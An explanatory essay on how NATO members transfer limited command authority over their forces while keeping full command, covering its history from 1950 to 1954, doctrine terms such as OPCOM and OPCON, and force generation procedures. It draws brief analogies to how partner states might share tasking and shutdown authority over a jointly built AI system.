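# NATO transfer of authority and divided command, and whether the model fits a jointly built AI

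## What are NATO's commanders, and why do members keep command of their own forces?

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance that twelve North American and European countries founded in April 1949. Its members have promised to help defend one another, but the alliance has very few forces of its own. For an operation, members lend it ships, aircraft and soldiers, and those forces then take orders from a NATO commander, who is often a foreigner. The formal act of lending, called a transfer of authority, gives the commander a defined and limited right to use the forces. The lending government sets the conditions and keeps all other authority over them.

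A similar division might suit a joint AI project, in which several states together build, own and run an advanced AI system. The partners would have to agree on who may give the system work and who has the final say over it. NATO's members have had to settle the same questions for their armed forces since 1950.

### Command, and who stands above the commander

The UK government's *AJP-01*, the British edition of NATO's senior doctrine manual, defines command as the authority vested in a member of the armed forces to direct, coordinate and control those forces, so a committee cannot hold it. The manual warns that "command" means less in an international setting than it does at home. A nation's complete authority over its own forces, covering administration as well as operations, is called full command. It exists only within national armed services, so a NATO commander never holds it and is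 instead given one of several lesser degrees of command.

Soldiers do not much like this. The same manual lists unity of command, with all forces under one designated commander, as a basic principle of multinational operations, but says that command arrangements will have to allow for the limits nations put on their contributions. Where a single command is not possible, commanders are to settle for unity of effort.

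Political authority over NATO's operations lies with the North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat. According to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*, the Council decides by unanimity and common accord, never by a vote. Ambassadors meet at least once a week and act on instructions from their capitals. Ministers and heads of government meet less often, but the Council's decisions have the same force at every level. Each member "retains complete sovereignty and responsibility for its own decisions". In practice, one government can stop the alliance from starting an operation.

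The Military Committee is below the Council and consists of the members' chiefs of defence, who head their countries' armed forces. Each chief has a military representative there for daily business. The committee gives the Council advice that all the chiefs have agreed on, and guidance to the commanders. NATO's *Military organisation and structures* calls it a link between the political leaders and the alliance's two strategic commanders.

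One of the two commanders is responsible for doctrine, training and future capabilities. The other, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), commands all NATO operations from the Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), near Mons in Belgium. Joint commands at Brunssum, Naples and Norfolk, Virginia, work under SHAPE; Norfolk got its first British commander in September 2026 (NATO, 2026). SACEUR plans an operation and works out what forces it needs, but he has to ask for them. NATO's *Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR)* states that he "requests these forces from NATO countries", with the Council's authorisation and at the Military Committee's direction. He also decides which powers the commanders below him will hold, but the Military Committee has to endorse that scheme and the Council has to approve it.

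SACEUR has to ask members for forces because NATO owns almost none. It owns and operates a fleet of E-3A AWACS radar aircraft, but describes this as a rarity and says that individual members own the vast majority of military assets under its banner. Those assets stay under national control until a government transfers them, under rules that vary by country. This applies even to forces kept at short notice. Under the NATO Readiness Initiative, which *AJP-01* describes, members kept 30 mechanised battalions, 30 air squadrons and 30 warships ready for use within 30 days, but NATO had no control over any of them until they deployed.

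American forces in Europe are a special case because SACEUR, by tradition an American officer, also heads US European Command, the American military's headquarters for the region. NATO's *Allied Command Operations (ACO)* calls him "dual-hatted". He answers to the Military Committee in his NATO post and to the US government in his national one. His national post lets him give orders to an American brigade in Germany without a transfer of authority, but he can give orders to a Dutch brigade nearby only if the Netherlands has granted him that power.

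The US president appoints SACEUR, the Senate confirms him and the Council approves him. The procedure does not require the president to pick an American, but officers who have held the post see difficulties in picking anyone else. Breaking Defense's *A non-American as Supreme Allied Commander of NATO* (2025) reported that General Christopher Cavoli, then SACEUR, told senators that a non-American in the post would be "problematic" and would raise challenges for nuclear command and control.

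### An alliance without commanders

In 1949 NATO had no command structure, only a Council, some committees of ministers and chiefs of staff, and five regional planning groups. At a meeting that October, the French defence minister asked whether the planning groups might become headquarters in a war. The American defence secretary, Louis Johnson, answered, "We are not ready for command groups," according to the historian Gregory Pedlow in NATO's *Forging the weapon* (2012). The United States did not want to be drawn deeper into Europe's defence.

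Western Europe had meanwhile been trying out a military headquarters without a commander. Britain, France and the three Benelux countries had set one up at Fontainebleau under an earlier pact, with Field Marshal Montgomery as its senior officer. He chaired a committee of the heads of the land, sea and air forces but had no real authority over them, and he quarrelled constantly with the French general in charge of the land forces. In 1948 he had written to the British defence minister that "a Chairman repeat Chairman would be useless" and asked for a supreme commander with full powers. In June 1950 he was still warning of "appalling and indescribable confusion" if the Soviet Union attacked.

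Montgomery wanted the job he was describing, or one very like it, so he was hardly a neutral witness. But Pedlow's account supports his main point, that when every government kept all authority over its forces, nobody could give an order the others had to follow.

Ten days after that last warning, North Korea invaded the South. American officials feared that Europe might be next, and within weeks the United States went from resisting a command structure to pressing for one. The Council agreed in September 1950 to create an integrated force. NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1950) gave the future supreme commander "sufficient delegated authority" to organise and train the national units that governments allocated to him, in peace as well as in war. The governments would decide later which units to allocate, and how many.

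### Truman's letter

In December 1950 the Council asked President Harry Truman to release General Dwight Eisenhower, who had led the Allied armies in Western Europe in the Second World War, and appointed him as the first SACEUR. The most important troops he would get were American. In a letter of 19 December Truman (1950) assigned Eisenhower "operational command, to the extent necessary for the accomplishment of your mission", of the US Army and Air Force in Europe and of US naval forces in the eastern Atlantic and the Mediterranean. The missions, routine employment, training and administration of these forces were to stay in existing American channels unless SACEUR had "overriding requirements".

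Truman's short letter to Eisenhower already contained most of the later system. Truman gave Eisenhower only the authority over American troops that his mission needed and left the rest where it was. He granted this authority himself, as commander-in-chief, and told Eisenhower to expect a separate directive about his responsibilities as SACEUR from NATO's Standing Group, a committee of American, British and French officers. Eisenhower's authority over American troops therefore did not depend on the Council.

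The letter is a weak precedent for trusting an ally, though, because Truman was putting American soldiers under an American general. The other members had more reason to worry about the terms, since they were putting their soldiers under a foreigner.

The two roles were not separate offices at first. U.S. European Command's *History of Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR)* records that Eisenhower, as SACEUR, was reluctant to also command all US forces in Europe. He agreed in May 1952, on condition that a four-star deputy with a separate American staff would run the US command and consult him only on fundamental policy and critical problems. His successor, General Matthew Ridgway, accepted both posts, and every SACEUR since has held both.

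National pride complicated the rest of the structure as well. Eisenhower grumbled about having to satisfy the "nationalistic aspirations of twelve different countries", according to NATO's history of the period.

### The army that Europe did not build

On 24 October 1950 France's prime minister, René Pleven, had put a far more radical plan to the National Assembly. It called for a European army, eventually including German units, under what CVCE (2011), a research centre on European integration, describes as a single military and political authority. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty for this European Defence Community in Paris on 27 May 1952. According to *The European Defense Community (EDC)*, by ALCIDE, a research project on the treaty, soldiers would have worn a new common uniform, and army corps would have combined units of different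 nationalities under supranational headquarters, with English as an auxiliary language. Only the forces that France needed for its overseas territories would have stayed outside.

Such an army would need no transfer of authority, because its troops would no longer belong to the governments that raised them. At Lisbon in February 1952, NATO's Council found that the treaty's principles suited the alliance's interests.

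Germany and the Benelux countries ratified the EDC treaty. Italy waited for France, and on 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to postpone the debate, which killed the treaty. CVCE's *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty* sets out the reasons. The Communists and General de Gaulle's party, which agreed on little else, saw the treaty as an unacceptable surrender of national sovereignty. But many deputies could not accept German rearmament nine years after the war. Others feared for a French army that was already losing in Indochina, resented American pressure, or thought the danger had eased since Stalin's death.

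The vote shows that a plan of this kind needs the consent of every parliament involved. Four of the six states had agreed to merge their armies, so it would be wrong to conclude that states will never do so. A group of scholars and policymakers, ALCIDE (2025), has proposed using the old treaty as the benchmark for a new European defence.

### The resolution of October 1954

After the plan for a European army failed, the allies took less than eight weeks to agree on another way to bring in West Germany. It would join both NATO and Western European Union, an enlarged version of the pact under which Montgomery had once served. Members of the union accepted ceilings on the forces they kept on the European mainland. On 22 October 1954 the Council completed the military side of the agreement with NATO's *Resolution adopted by the North Atlantic Council to implement Section IV* (1954). Governments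 kept their own national armies but accepted a good deal of supervision.

Paragraph 4 put all forces that members stationed in the area of Allied Command Europe under SACEUR or another NATO command. The area ran from the northern tip of Norway to the Mediterranean, but paragraph 15 excluded North Africa. The exceptions were forces for the defence of overseas territories and any others that NATO recognised as suitable to remain under national command. For the second exception, a government had to report the forces to the Council and state its reasons broadly (paragraph 5). Under present practice, by contrast, forces are national until a government hands them over.

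Any later change in the split between NATO and national forces had to go through the Annual Review, in which the allies examined each other's defence plans. The review grew out of a 1951 exercise in which three senior officials, an American, a Frenchman and a Briton, questioned every government on the Council's behalf about its military programme and economy. Ismay, NATO's first secretary general, was proud of the exercise. He recalled in *NATO the first five years 1949-1954* that governments "parted with some of their most jealously guarded secrets", but he also admitted that some members were unhappy with the conclusions.

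SACEUR's powers also grew. Paragraph 11 let him call for reports on the strength, equipment and supplies of the forces under him, and required him to make field inspections. Paragraph 13 confirmed that his peacetime powers covered training, and gave him "direct control over the higher training" of all national forces assigned to him. Four years earlier, Truman had left the training of American troops under American control. SACEUR had less freedom over supply. He could direct the use of the logistic support that governments made available to him, but he had to consult them about requirements and priorities and needed their agreement on where the stocks would go.

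Paragraph 7, on the movement of combat forces, required all deployments to follow NATO strategy. SACEUR would determine where forces were located, after "consultation and agreement" with the national authorities. Forces under SACEUR within the area could not be "redeployed or used operationally within that area" without his consent, subject to political guidance from the Council where appropriate.

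So SACEUR could not station a French division somewhere against France's wishes, and France could not move that division to another part of the area, or use it there, against SACEUR's. Appealing to the Council was unlikely to free a government from the rule, since the Council decided by consensus and any other member could withhold its agreement. The restriction applied only to combat forces under SACEUR, and only to their movement and use inside the area. As worded, paragraph 7 did not require a government to get anyone's consent before taking its troops out of the area altogether. The resolution also set no penalty for a member that ignored the rule.

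Other paragraphs had a similar effect. Paragraph 8 kept forces integrated at the level of the army group, a formation of several armies, and made integration the rule one level down wherever units of several nations worked on a common task in the same area. National units were to share large headquarters and much of their supply organisation, which would make it harder for any one of them to fight a separate war. Paragraph 14 required an officer of SACEUR's command to regularly give Western European Union the findings from the reports and inspections about its members' forces on the mainland, so that its council could check that they were keeping to their ceilings. An Annual Review recommendation that would take a country above its ceiling could be accepted only if the union's members approved it unanimously.

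Integration therefore both served and bound the members. It gave them a commander who could organise and train their combined forces before a war began. It also gave each member information about neighbouring armies and a say, through SACEUR and the Council, in how those armies moved. SACEUR could veto certain movements of a German or Belgian division, but Germany and Belgium kept full command of their own forces.

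### The two questions for a jointly built AI

The partners in a joint AI project would face the same two questions that Truman and the Council faced in the 1950s: who may assign the work, and who keeps the final say. For AI, the first concerns tasking authority, the right to decide what work the system does. The second concerns ultimate authority, the right to retrain, copy, restrict, withdraw or shut down the system.

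The core of a modern AI system is a model, which consists largely of a huge collection of numbers called weights. These determine how the model responds to what a user gives it. Developers produce the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights, using vast amounts of data and practice tasks, until the model performs well. Further training changes the weights, which changes what the model can do and how it behaves.

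The finished weights are a computer file that anyone who has it can copy, and every copy has the abilities of the original. Training and running the most advanced models takes data centres with many thousands of specialised chips. A state with a copy of the weights still needs such chips to run the model on a large scale, and whoever controls the chips can limit how many copies run at once.

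## What exactly does a nation keep, and what does it hand over?

NATO's senior manual, *Allied Joint Doctrine* (AJP-01, 2022), defines seven terms that separate the right to use forces from the final say over them. A government that transfers forces specifies the degree of authority it is granting, which determines what the NATO commander may order and what he must request. The commanders' authority still derives from the resolution of October 1954, according to *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), NATO's manual on running operations.

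In a hypothetical case, the Netherlands transfers a brigade of about 4,000 soldiers for an operation in Lithuania. The brigade has three combat battalions of several hundred soldiers each, supported by artillery, engineers and supply troops. The North Atlantic Council has approved a plan to defend Lithuania that requires the brigade to hold the ground around a river crossing.

### The seven terms

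Nations keep full command, which is complete authority over their forces. According to NATO, they hand over only operational command or operational control, so a newspaper report that the Dutch brigade is "under NATO command" omits the most important fact, which is how much authority the Netherlands handed over.

Operational command (OPCOM) is the broader of the two. Its holder may assign missions or tasks to subordinate commanders, deploy units, reassign forces, and keep or delegate the lower degrees of authority. OPCOM does not include responsibility for administration.

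Operational control (OPCON) lets a commander direct forces to accomplish specific missions or tasks, usually within limits of function, time or location. The commander may deploy the units and give others tactical command or tactical control of them, but may not use parts of a unit separately and has no administrative or logistic control.

Tactical command (TACOM) is the authority to assign tasks to forces for a mission that a higher commander has already set. The 2019 edition of NATO's operations manual, *AJP-3*, since replaced by the 2025 edition, explains it more fully. A superior uses tactical command to lend out a unit that he will need intact for a later role, and the loan ends when the task is complete or the time runs out. For example, a Danish general who had to get his troops over a river might receive tactical command of a Dutch brigade for two days. He could tell it which bank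 to guard, but not take it with him when he advanced.

Tactical control (TACON) is the detailed and usually local direction of movements or manoeuvres. It generally applies when one unit is inside another's area. If the Dutch brigade spent a week in the area of a Polish division, the Polish commander would decide which ground it occupied and coordinate its part in the local defence, but would have no authority over its mission.

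Administrative control (ADCON) is authority over personnel management, supply, services and other matters outside the operational mission. No NATO commander has it over the forces that nations assign to him. The manual is not quite consistent on this, because a later paragraph allows delegating authority "for a defined matter as administrative control", and a British addition lets a unit come under administrative control for certain matters only. Both passages make sense if the two headquarters belong to the same nation, which is probably the intended case.

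Logistics control (LOGCON) lets a NATO commander synchronise, prioritise and integrate the work of the logistics units assigned to him, including the national support elements through which countries supply their own troops. Each nation chooses whether to grant it, in the letter that sets out the transfer. LOGCON gives the commander no authority over supplies that the nation owns, except as the transfer or NATO's logistics policy provides. He could decide that Dutch fuel lorries cross a bridge before German ones, but without such a provision he could not give the Dutch fuel to the Germans. The definition was not settled when the manual came out, because NATO had sent it to its terminology office for modification.

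Coordinating authority is a weaker power outside the list of seven. NATO says its holder can require organisations to consult one another but cannot compel them to agree. If discussion fails, the holder has to refer the matter to someone with more authority.

The 2025 manual also lists five activities that distinguish the degrees of authority: reorganising a force for a task, assigning it missions, delegating authority over it, coordinating its movement and protection, and planning. A commander with operational command can do all five. With operational control, he cannot reorganise the force and faces limits on the missions he can assign. With tactical command, he can assign only tasks within someone else's mission, and with tactical control he can do little more than coordinate movement and protection. The five activities do not include pay, promotion or discipline.

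### Operational command or operational control

A government's main choice is between operational command and operational control, which NATO calls "very distinct". Under operational command, the commander, usually SACEUR, can use the forces throughout his assigned area of operations. Under operational control, he can use them only for the strategic plan that the Council has approved, and he must keep their structure intact unless the parties agree otherwise.

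The Netherlands has a seat on the Council, so it has helped to approve the plan and knows roughly what its soldiers will have to do. The broader the plan, the less this protects them. A plan for the defence of Lithuania would keep the brigade out of Romania, but a plan for NATO's whole eastern border would let the commander send it there. Operational control would then give the commander almost as much power as operational command, and the main remaining difference would be the ban on splitting the brigade.

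The contrast was starker in the 2019 edition, where NATO wrote that a commander may employ forces under operational command "for any purpose". The 2025 explanation refers instead to his area of operations. Under operational control, by contrast, a nation might lend its forces for a single phase of one operation. The commander can still give them a mission that differs from his own overall mission, as long as the two are related.

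NATO gives two practical reasons for the ban on splitting units. The first is supply. A Dutch battalion gets its fuel, repairs and medical care through its brigade, and a Polish division 200 kilometres away might not stock the right spare parts. The second is that many contributions are themselves multinational, and their parts depend on one another to function. The 2019 edition also allowed that a nation may have its own political interest in limiting how others use its troops. The Dutch government, for example, may have told parliament that the brigade would fight as one formation under a Dutch brigadier. If a NATO commander could send its three battalions to three different divisions, the brigadier would have little left to command beyond the headquarters.

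### Who may give which order

The table applies these rules to the brigade. "NATO" means the commander who received the authority directly from the Netherlands.

| Order | After a transfer of operational command | After a transfer of operational control |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the river crossing in Lithuania | NATO | NATO, because the mission is in the approved plan |
| Move the brigade to Romania | NATO, if Romania is in the commander's area of operations | NATO only if the approved plan covers Romania; otherwise the Netherlands must agree to new terms |
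| Detach a battalion for separate use | NATO | NATO only with Dutch agreement |
| Change the mission from defence to attack | NATO | NATO, if the new mission is related and within the plan |
| Discipline a soldier | The Netherlands | The Netherlands |
| Resupply the brigade | The Netherlands; NATO may set priorities if it has logistics control | The Netherlands; NATO may set priorities if it has logistics control |
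| Promote the brigade's commander | The Netherlands | The Netherlands |
| Bring the brigade home | The Netherlands | The Netherlands |

The powers in the last four rows belong to full command, so it makes no difference to them which degree the Netherlands chose. The US Army's *The Army in Multinational Operations* (2024) compares the NATO degrees and shows that internal discipline, the appointment of subordinate commanders and directive authority over logistics come with full command alone. The clearest statement on bringing forces home is also American. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Multinational Operations* (2019) states that the US president can end American participation in a multinational operation at any time, and it treats "full command" as NATO's name for this kind of national authority.

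The first four rows are less tidy in practice, because the conditions on a transfer can remove much of the authority that its stated degree implies. NATO describes every transfer as conditional, with each nation setting limits on function, time and location. A nation may also restrict a commander's influence over maintenance, supply, some medical care, and movement within or between theatres. The Netherlands could therefore transfer operational command and still rule out the use of its forces in Romania.

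### What happens further down the chain

The Dutch brigade would seldom receive orders directly from SACEUR, although he traditionally has operational command during an operation (Prescott, 2022, *Understanding Supported/Supporting Interrelationships*). Prescott, an American officer at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes an invented case in which SACEUR wants to secure freedom of navigation and gives a southern task force operational control of the forces it needs for its share of the work. Under NATO's *AJP-3(B)* (2011), SACEUR already normally delegated operational control to a joint force commander once the force had assembled.

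NATO distinguishes this delegation from a transfer. A transfer moves authority from one chain of command to another, in this case from the Dutch chain to NATO's, while delegation moves it down within a single chain. A commander cannot delegate more authority than he has, and he can always change the conditions he has set for a subordinate.

Under these rules, whether a government's consent is needed depends on the authority it transferred at the top of the chain, which may be greater than the authority of the officer who directs its troops from day to day. Suppose the joint force commander at Brunssum has operational control of the Dutch brigade and wants to detach a battalion. If the Netherlands transferred operational command to SACEUR, then SACEUR imposed the limit on the Brunssum commander and can lift it without asking The Hague. If the Netherlands transferred only operational control,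 SACEUR has no further authority to give, and somebody has to ask the Dutch government. The Brunssum commander's orders would list the same authority in both cases, so the government cannot use them to determine whether its consent is needed.

Commanders of UN operations have less freedom to assign national forces onward to the heads of their land, sea or air components. Under U.S. Army doctrine, they need the approval of the governments concerned.

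The Joint Chiefs of Staff point out that forces in a multinational operation always have at least two chains of command, one multinational, such as NATO's, and one national. Each nation normally sets up a national component that administers its troops, reports home and puts the national view to the multinational commander. The same terms can appear in both chains. According to the British additions to NATO's senior manual, the Chief of the Defence Staff delegates operational command of British forces to a British joint commander, normally at Northwood near London. In a coalition, the joint commander usually appoints a commander for the national contingent. A British officer who hears "operational command" may therefore have to ask whether it refers to Northwood or to NATO.

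### One term, two meanings

The United States uses several of the same abbreviations but defines some differently. The broadest authority it gives a commander in the field is combatant command authority (COCOM). A combatant commander heads a large American command that covers a region or a function, such as US European Command. He cannot delegate this authority, according to Wikipedia's *Combatant command*, so it cannot pass to a NATO subordinate. COCOM is a step below full command. The president keeps national command even over the combatant commanders and, in the words of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "cannot relinquish" it.

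As an American commander, SACEUR may hold this authority over an American brigade, in addition to whatever degree of authority the United States has transferred to him as a NATO commander.

Operational control causes more confusion, because the American and NATO systems use the term differently. The U.S. Army's *Command & Support Relationships* defines it as normally giving a commander "full authority to organize commands and forces" and to employ them as he considers necessary for his missions. It does not include authority over logistics, administration, discipline, internal organisation or unit training. Because internal organisation is excluded, it is somewhat unclear how far he may break up a single unit. Even so, American operational control is in many ways closer to NATO's operational command than to NATO's operational control.

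Suppose the corps commander in Lithuania is an American whose orders give him OPCON of the Dutch brigade. The enemy breaks through a Polish division next to the brigade, and the American takes a Dutch battalion to close the gap, as he has done with American battalions throughout his career. The Dutch brigadier objects that the Netherlands never agreed to let anyone split the brigade. The brigadier is right under NATO's definition of OPCON, but the two headquarters have to settle that in the middle of a battle.

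The opposite mistake is also possible. A German general with operational control of an American brigade might keep it whole when the Americans expected him to regroup it. A member of Congress who knows only the American definition could conclude that the general has far more power over American soldiers than he does.

When NATO and American definitions differ, the NATO definition applies in a NATO headquarters. The U.S. Army tells its officers that the definitions differ and that the United States, as a member, has agreed to NATO's. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise instruct American commanders in a multinational command to follow multinational doctrine that the United States has ratified. An officer who has used the American definition for twenty years still has to remember to use NATO's when he is tired and short of time.

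The U.S. Army's *FM 3-16* (2014), the predecessor of the 2024 manual, lists "combined operational control" and "command less operational control" as terms specific to operations in South Korea. It also describes terminology as a problem in multinational forces generally and recommends that all the forces and agencies involved write and distribute an agreed lexicon.

Shared definitions may not be enough. The *C2 insights paper* (2007) advises commanders who receive forces under tactical control to spell out in each case who may position the units, who sets priorities and who approves missions, which suggests that the term itself doesn't settle these points.

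Some of the words have also changed meaning within a single tradition. The "operational command" that Truman gave Eisenhower in 1950 normally left missions in American channels, but assigning missions now comes first in NATO's definition of the term. As late as 2011, NATO noted that "OPCOM" could mean the forces themselves as well as the authority over them. In the 2025 operations manual, "to retain" authority means to take it back after a subordinate has finished his mission, while in the senior manual's definition of operational command, "retain" is most naturally read as "keep".

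A treaty or contract that used these terms for another purpose would have to list each power separately, as the table does. The abbreviations are useful shorthand among people who have trained together, but even those people need reminders of what they mean.

### Is full command really kept?

NATO says that transferred personnel "always remain under full command of their sending nations". Read literally, this is hard to reconcile with NATO's own definition of full command, which covers every aspect of military operations. After a transfer of operational command, the Netherlands no longer decides what the brigade does in Lithuania. If it kept giving operational orders, the battalions would receive orders from two sources, which the transfer was supposed to prevent. The U.S. Army describes what the parent nation's commander keeps more exactly, as "command less operational control".

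Full command makes better sense as the authority from which the others come. The NATO commander can direct the brigade because the Netherlands has allowed it, on Dutch conditions, and the Netherlands keeps whatever authority it did not hand over. This reading fits the rest of the doctrine. The question then becomes how much influence a government has in practice once it has given up the daily use of its troops.

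A nation keeps more influence over its troops than a list of its administrative powers would suggest. A Dutch brigadier may take orders from a NATO general, but his promotion and next post depend on the Dutch government. The U.S. Army observed in 2014 that multinational commanders have difficulty removing forces or individuals from other nations, so the general cannot easily remove him. When the two chains of command disagree, the brigadier has good reason to listen to the Dutch one. Control of supplies also gives the nation influence. A commander with operational command may order an attack, but the brigade cannot sustain it for long if the Netherlands declines to send ammunition.

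The power to bring the brigade home is the strongest power a nation keeps, but also the clumsiest. If a NATO commander orders an attack at dawn and the Dutch cabinet hears about it at noon, the cabinet can end the transfer, but it cannot undo the attack. Pulling the brigade out mid-battle would endanger neighbouring units and quite possibly the brigade itself. The power is therefore much more useful before the fighting starts, when a threat to leave can still change the plan.

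Governments seem to know this, because they do not rely on full command alone. According to the British additions to NATO's senior manual, Britain maintains "multiple touchpoints" in NATO headquarters to keep national oversight. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) goes further and recommends that a national representative with the authority to veto missions accompany every transfer of forces to the air commander. There would be little need for such a representative if full command already gave a government a timely say over how others used its aircraft.

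According to the same manual, the control that nations hand over depends on the asset. Aircraft follow the usual arrangement, in which the air commander has operational control of the forces assigned to him and tactical command of others that nations make available for tasking. For satellites, NATO expects nations to maintain command and control of their own systems. Its space commander could receive operational control of space capabilities, or only of the data, products and services that nations provide, so a country can give NATO satellite images while keeping control of the satellite.

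A satellite's owner has its own staff at the controls and can cut off the images within minutes. The Netherlands has the same formal full command of its brigade, but the brigade is in Lithuania as part of somebody else's plan, and getting it back could take weeks. The practical value of full command therefore depends a good deal on who physically controls the asset. Partners in a joint AI project would have reason to ask where the weights and chips are, and whose staff run them, before relying on a written right to shut the system down.

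## How does a transfer of authority happen, and how does it end?

Suppose Russian troops gather near Lithuania and the Dutch government is willing to send its brigade. No NATO commander can give the brigade an order until the Council has approved an operation, SACEUR has asked for troops, and the Netherlands has offered the brigade and then handed over authority in a written message. These steps can take longer than an attack would allow, so NATO has tried to get governments to settle as much as possible beforehand.

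### From the Council's decision to the national message

Under NATO's 2011 operations manual, the Council first issues an initiating directive ordering the military to plan. SACEUR's staff then write a concept of operations, an outline of how the force would do its job. When the Council approves the concept, it should also issue a force activation directive if possible, so that SACEUR can look for troops while his staff write the full operation plan.

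SACEUR works out how many troops each task requires, then tells the members why and when he needs a force. His headquarters sends them a list of the people and equipment required, called the combined joint statement of requirements. The list might include a mechanised brigade, a field hospital and two helicopter squadrons, but it does not assign them to particular countries. Governments make informal offers, and SACEUR calls a force generation conference to match the offers to the list. According to NATO, each government makes the final decision on what it contributes. Governments are also supposed to state their caveats at this stage, while SACEUR can still look for a different unit.

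Once the Council has approved the operation plan and the force list is ready, the Council issues an execution directive. SACEUR then sends the participating nations an activation order, which starts the release of their forces. The order does not by itself give him authority over Dutch forces. The Netherlands grants that authority in its own transfer message, which names the units, states the degree of authority, and sets conditions of function, time and place. For example, the Netherlands might grant him operational control of the brigade for six months from 1 March, for defensive tasks in Lithuania only.

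Under the manual, the Council may let SACEUR deploy a headquarters and supporting units, or the entire force, before the Council issues the execution directive if the case is urgent. A government that wants to move troops earlier than that must do so under its own command. Countries outside NATO follow much the same steps, but they also sign letters of agreement on their participation, finance and security, because they are not parties to NATO's procedures.

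The current (2025) edition of the manual keeps most of this sequence but changes the moment of transfer. In 2011 nations were to hand over their forces on arrival in the area of operations. NATO now wants them to do it "as early as possible and operationally feasible", either in an assembly area that NATO has chosen or at the point of embarkation. The Dutch army would have run the brigade's journey across Germany and Poland under the 2011 rule. Now SACEUR could have authority over the brigade before it leaves the Netherlands, and could decide whether it or a German brigade gets the trains first. But the Dutch government would give up part of its control sooner, when it knows less about how the crisis will develop.

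NATO has not revised the manual consistently. In another paragraph of the 2025 edition, nations still transfer authority over their forces on arrival. The wording is nearly the same as in 2011, so the paragraph is probably a leftover. The 2011 edition already made an exception for the NATO Response Force, a pool of troops kept ready for emergencies, whose members transferred authority before they began to deploy. The new rule extends roughly the same treatment to everyone.

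The 2025 edition also describes the search for forces as continuing throughout an operation for as long as the statement of requirements has gaps, so NATO evidently expects some gaps.

### From SACEUR to the commander in the field

The Dutch message starts a series of delegations inside NATO. SACEUR confirms who will exercise authority at each level, and an operations centre at SHAPE makes sure the receiving commander gets a specified degree of it. The Dutch government takes no part in these decisions, but its conditions apply at every level because no commander can delegate more authority than he has.

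A commander who delegates authority remains responsible for the result and can take the authority back. In the 2025 manual's terms, he "regains" it if he steps in while the subordinate is still using it, and "retains" it if he waits until the mission is complete. Suppose SACEUR has let the Brunssum commander decide when the brigade may cross the river. SACEUR regains that authority if he cancels the crossing on the second day and makes the decision himself, and retains it if he lets the crossing go ahead and takes over again afterwards.

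Both words describe relations between a senior and a junior officer in one chain of command. The Dutch government is outside that chain, so it can refuse a particular use of its troops or end the transfer, but it cannot take over the crossing.

### Standing arrangements

Some forces are under NATO's authority every day, without a new round of offers and directives. The 2025 manual allows for this because nations can transfer authority in response to either an execution directive or "a specific arrangement".

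Air policing is the clearest example. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no fighter jets suitable for guarding their own airspace, so since 2004 other NATO members have taken turns stationing some there. If an unidentified aircraft approaches, a NATO air operations centre orders the fighters into the air. The aircraft would be gone within minutes, so the centre cannot wait for permission from the Council or the government that owns the jets. Governments accept this arrangement because the pilots' task is limited to identifying and escorting aircraft, and each country can bring its jets home at the end of its turn.

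NATO's standing naval groups work similarly. Members contribute frigates, destroyers and minehunters for some months at a time. Each ship comes under NATO's authority when it joins a group and returns to national control when it leaves. The groups are permanent, though their ships rotate. Here too, the governments have agreed on the main tasks in advance, and they can let a contribution lapse by not sending another ship.

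Parties can also settle the terms of a transfer in a standing agreement before any transfer takes place. *Rebalancing NATO's Command* (Ruiz Palmer and Simón, 2026) reports that Eurocorps, a multinational army headquarters that several European states set up under their own treaty, has an agreement with NATO covering its possible use under SACEUR's operational command. The parties therefore don't have to argue about the degree of authority, but somebody still has to decide to send the troops.

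### Forces tied to plans in advance

Defending Lithuania would take far more than a few fighters and ships. In 2023 NATO's leaders approved three regional plans for defending the alliance's northern, central and southern areas. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) calls plans of this kind advance plans, which address a threat before it occurs, unlike response plans, which deal with a crisis that has already begun. The U.S. Department of War reported that General Cavoli, then SACEUR, said the regional plans blend the frontline countries' national defence plans into NATO's own. Lithuania's plan for its own army is therefore part of the plan that the Dutch brigade would join.

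The NATO Force Model, which replaced the NATO Response Force in July 2024, supplies the troops for these plans. Members designate forces that are available to SACEUR in peacetime and a larger pool for a crisis or war. NATO (2025) sorts them by how soon they can be ready:

| Tier | Readiness |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 10 days |
| 2 | 10 to 30 days |
| 3 | 30 to 180 days |

NATO aimed to have 300,000 troops at high readiness, up from about 40,000, and to assign them to specific plans in advance, according to the Egmont Institute's *The New Force Model*. A Dutch brigade assigned to defend Lithuania, for example, can study the ground, train with its neighbours and find out which bridges will carry its vehicles.

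But assigning the brigade to a plan does not transfer authority over it. The crisis pool consists only of forces that members have said they can provide. The Force Model removes much of the work that would otherwise follow a Council decision, because the Dutch cabinet has already considered the request, the planners know where the brigade would go, and the two sides may have agreed on the degree of authority. The Netherlands must still decide whether to make the final transfer, though refusing would now leave a visible gap in a plan it had approved.

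Nicholas Williams and Simon Lunn, two former NATO officials, think the pressure on governments has become too strong. During the Cold War, defence ministers set the level of ambition every two years and governments declared each year what they would provide, so politicians controlled the requirements. For the regional plans, SHAPE deals directly with the national chiefs of defence and their staffs. The plans reportedly run to 4,500 pages and had no cost estimate when leaders approved them. Commitments remain voluntary, but Williams and Lunn expect ministers to struggle to challenge a demand that SACEUR presents as a military necessity (*NATO’s revival of collective defence and the challenge of national commitments*, 2024). They want national parliaments to examine the process.

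Their worry is plausible for a small country whose defence ministry cannot check SHAPE's calculations. It is less convincing as a claim about every member, because the United States cut its commitments in 2026.

### What can SACEUR do without a new Council decision?

Public sources give only part of the answer because the regional plans and NATO's crisis procedures manual are not public. SACEUR can use the forces he already has, within the limits governments set when they transferred those forces. For example, he can order fighters on alert to intercept an aircraft or send a standing naval group to another part of its area.

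SACEUR can also prepare troops before the Council decides to send them. In June 2015 NATO's defence ministers authorised him to alert troops, move them to staging areas and get them ready to leave. Under the 2011 manual, conditions written into a standing defence plan could start force activation without a new Council directive. Starting activation meant asking nations for forces, and the later steps, including the execution directive and the national transfers, still had to follow.

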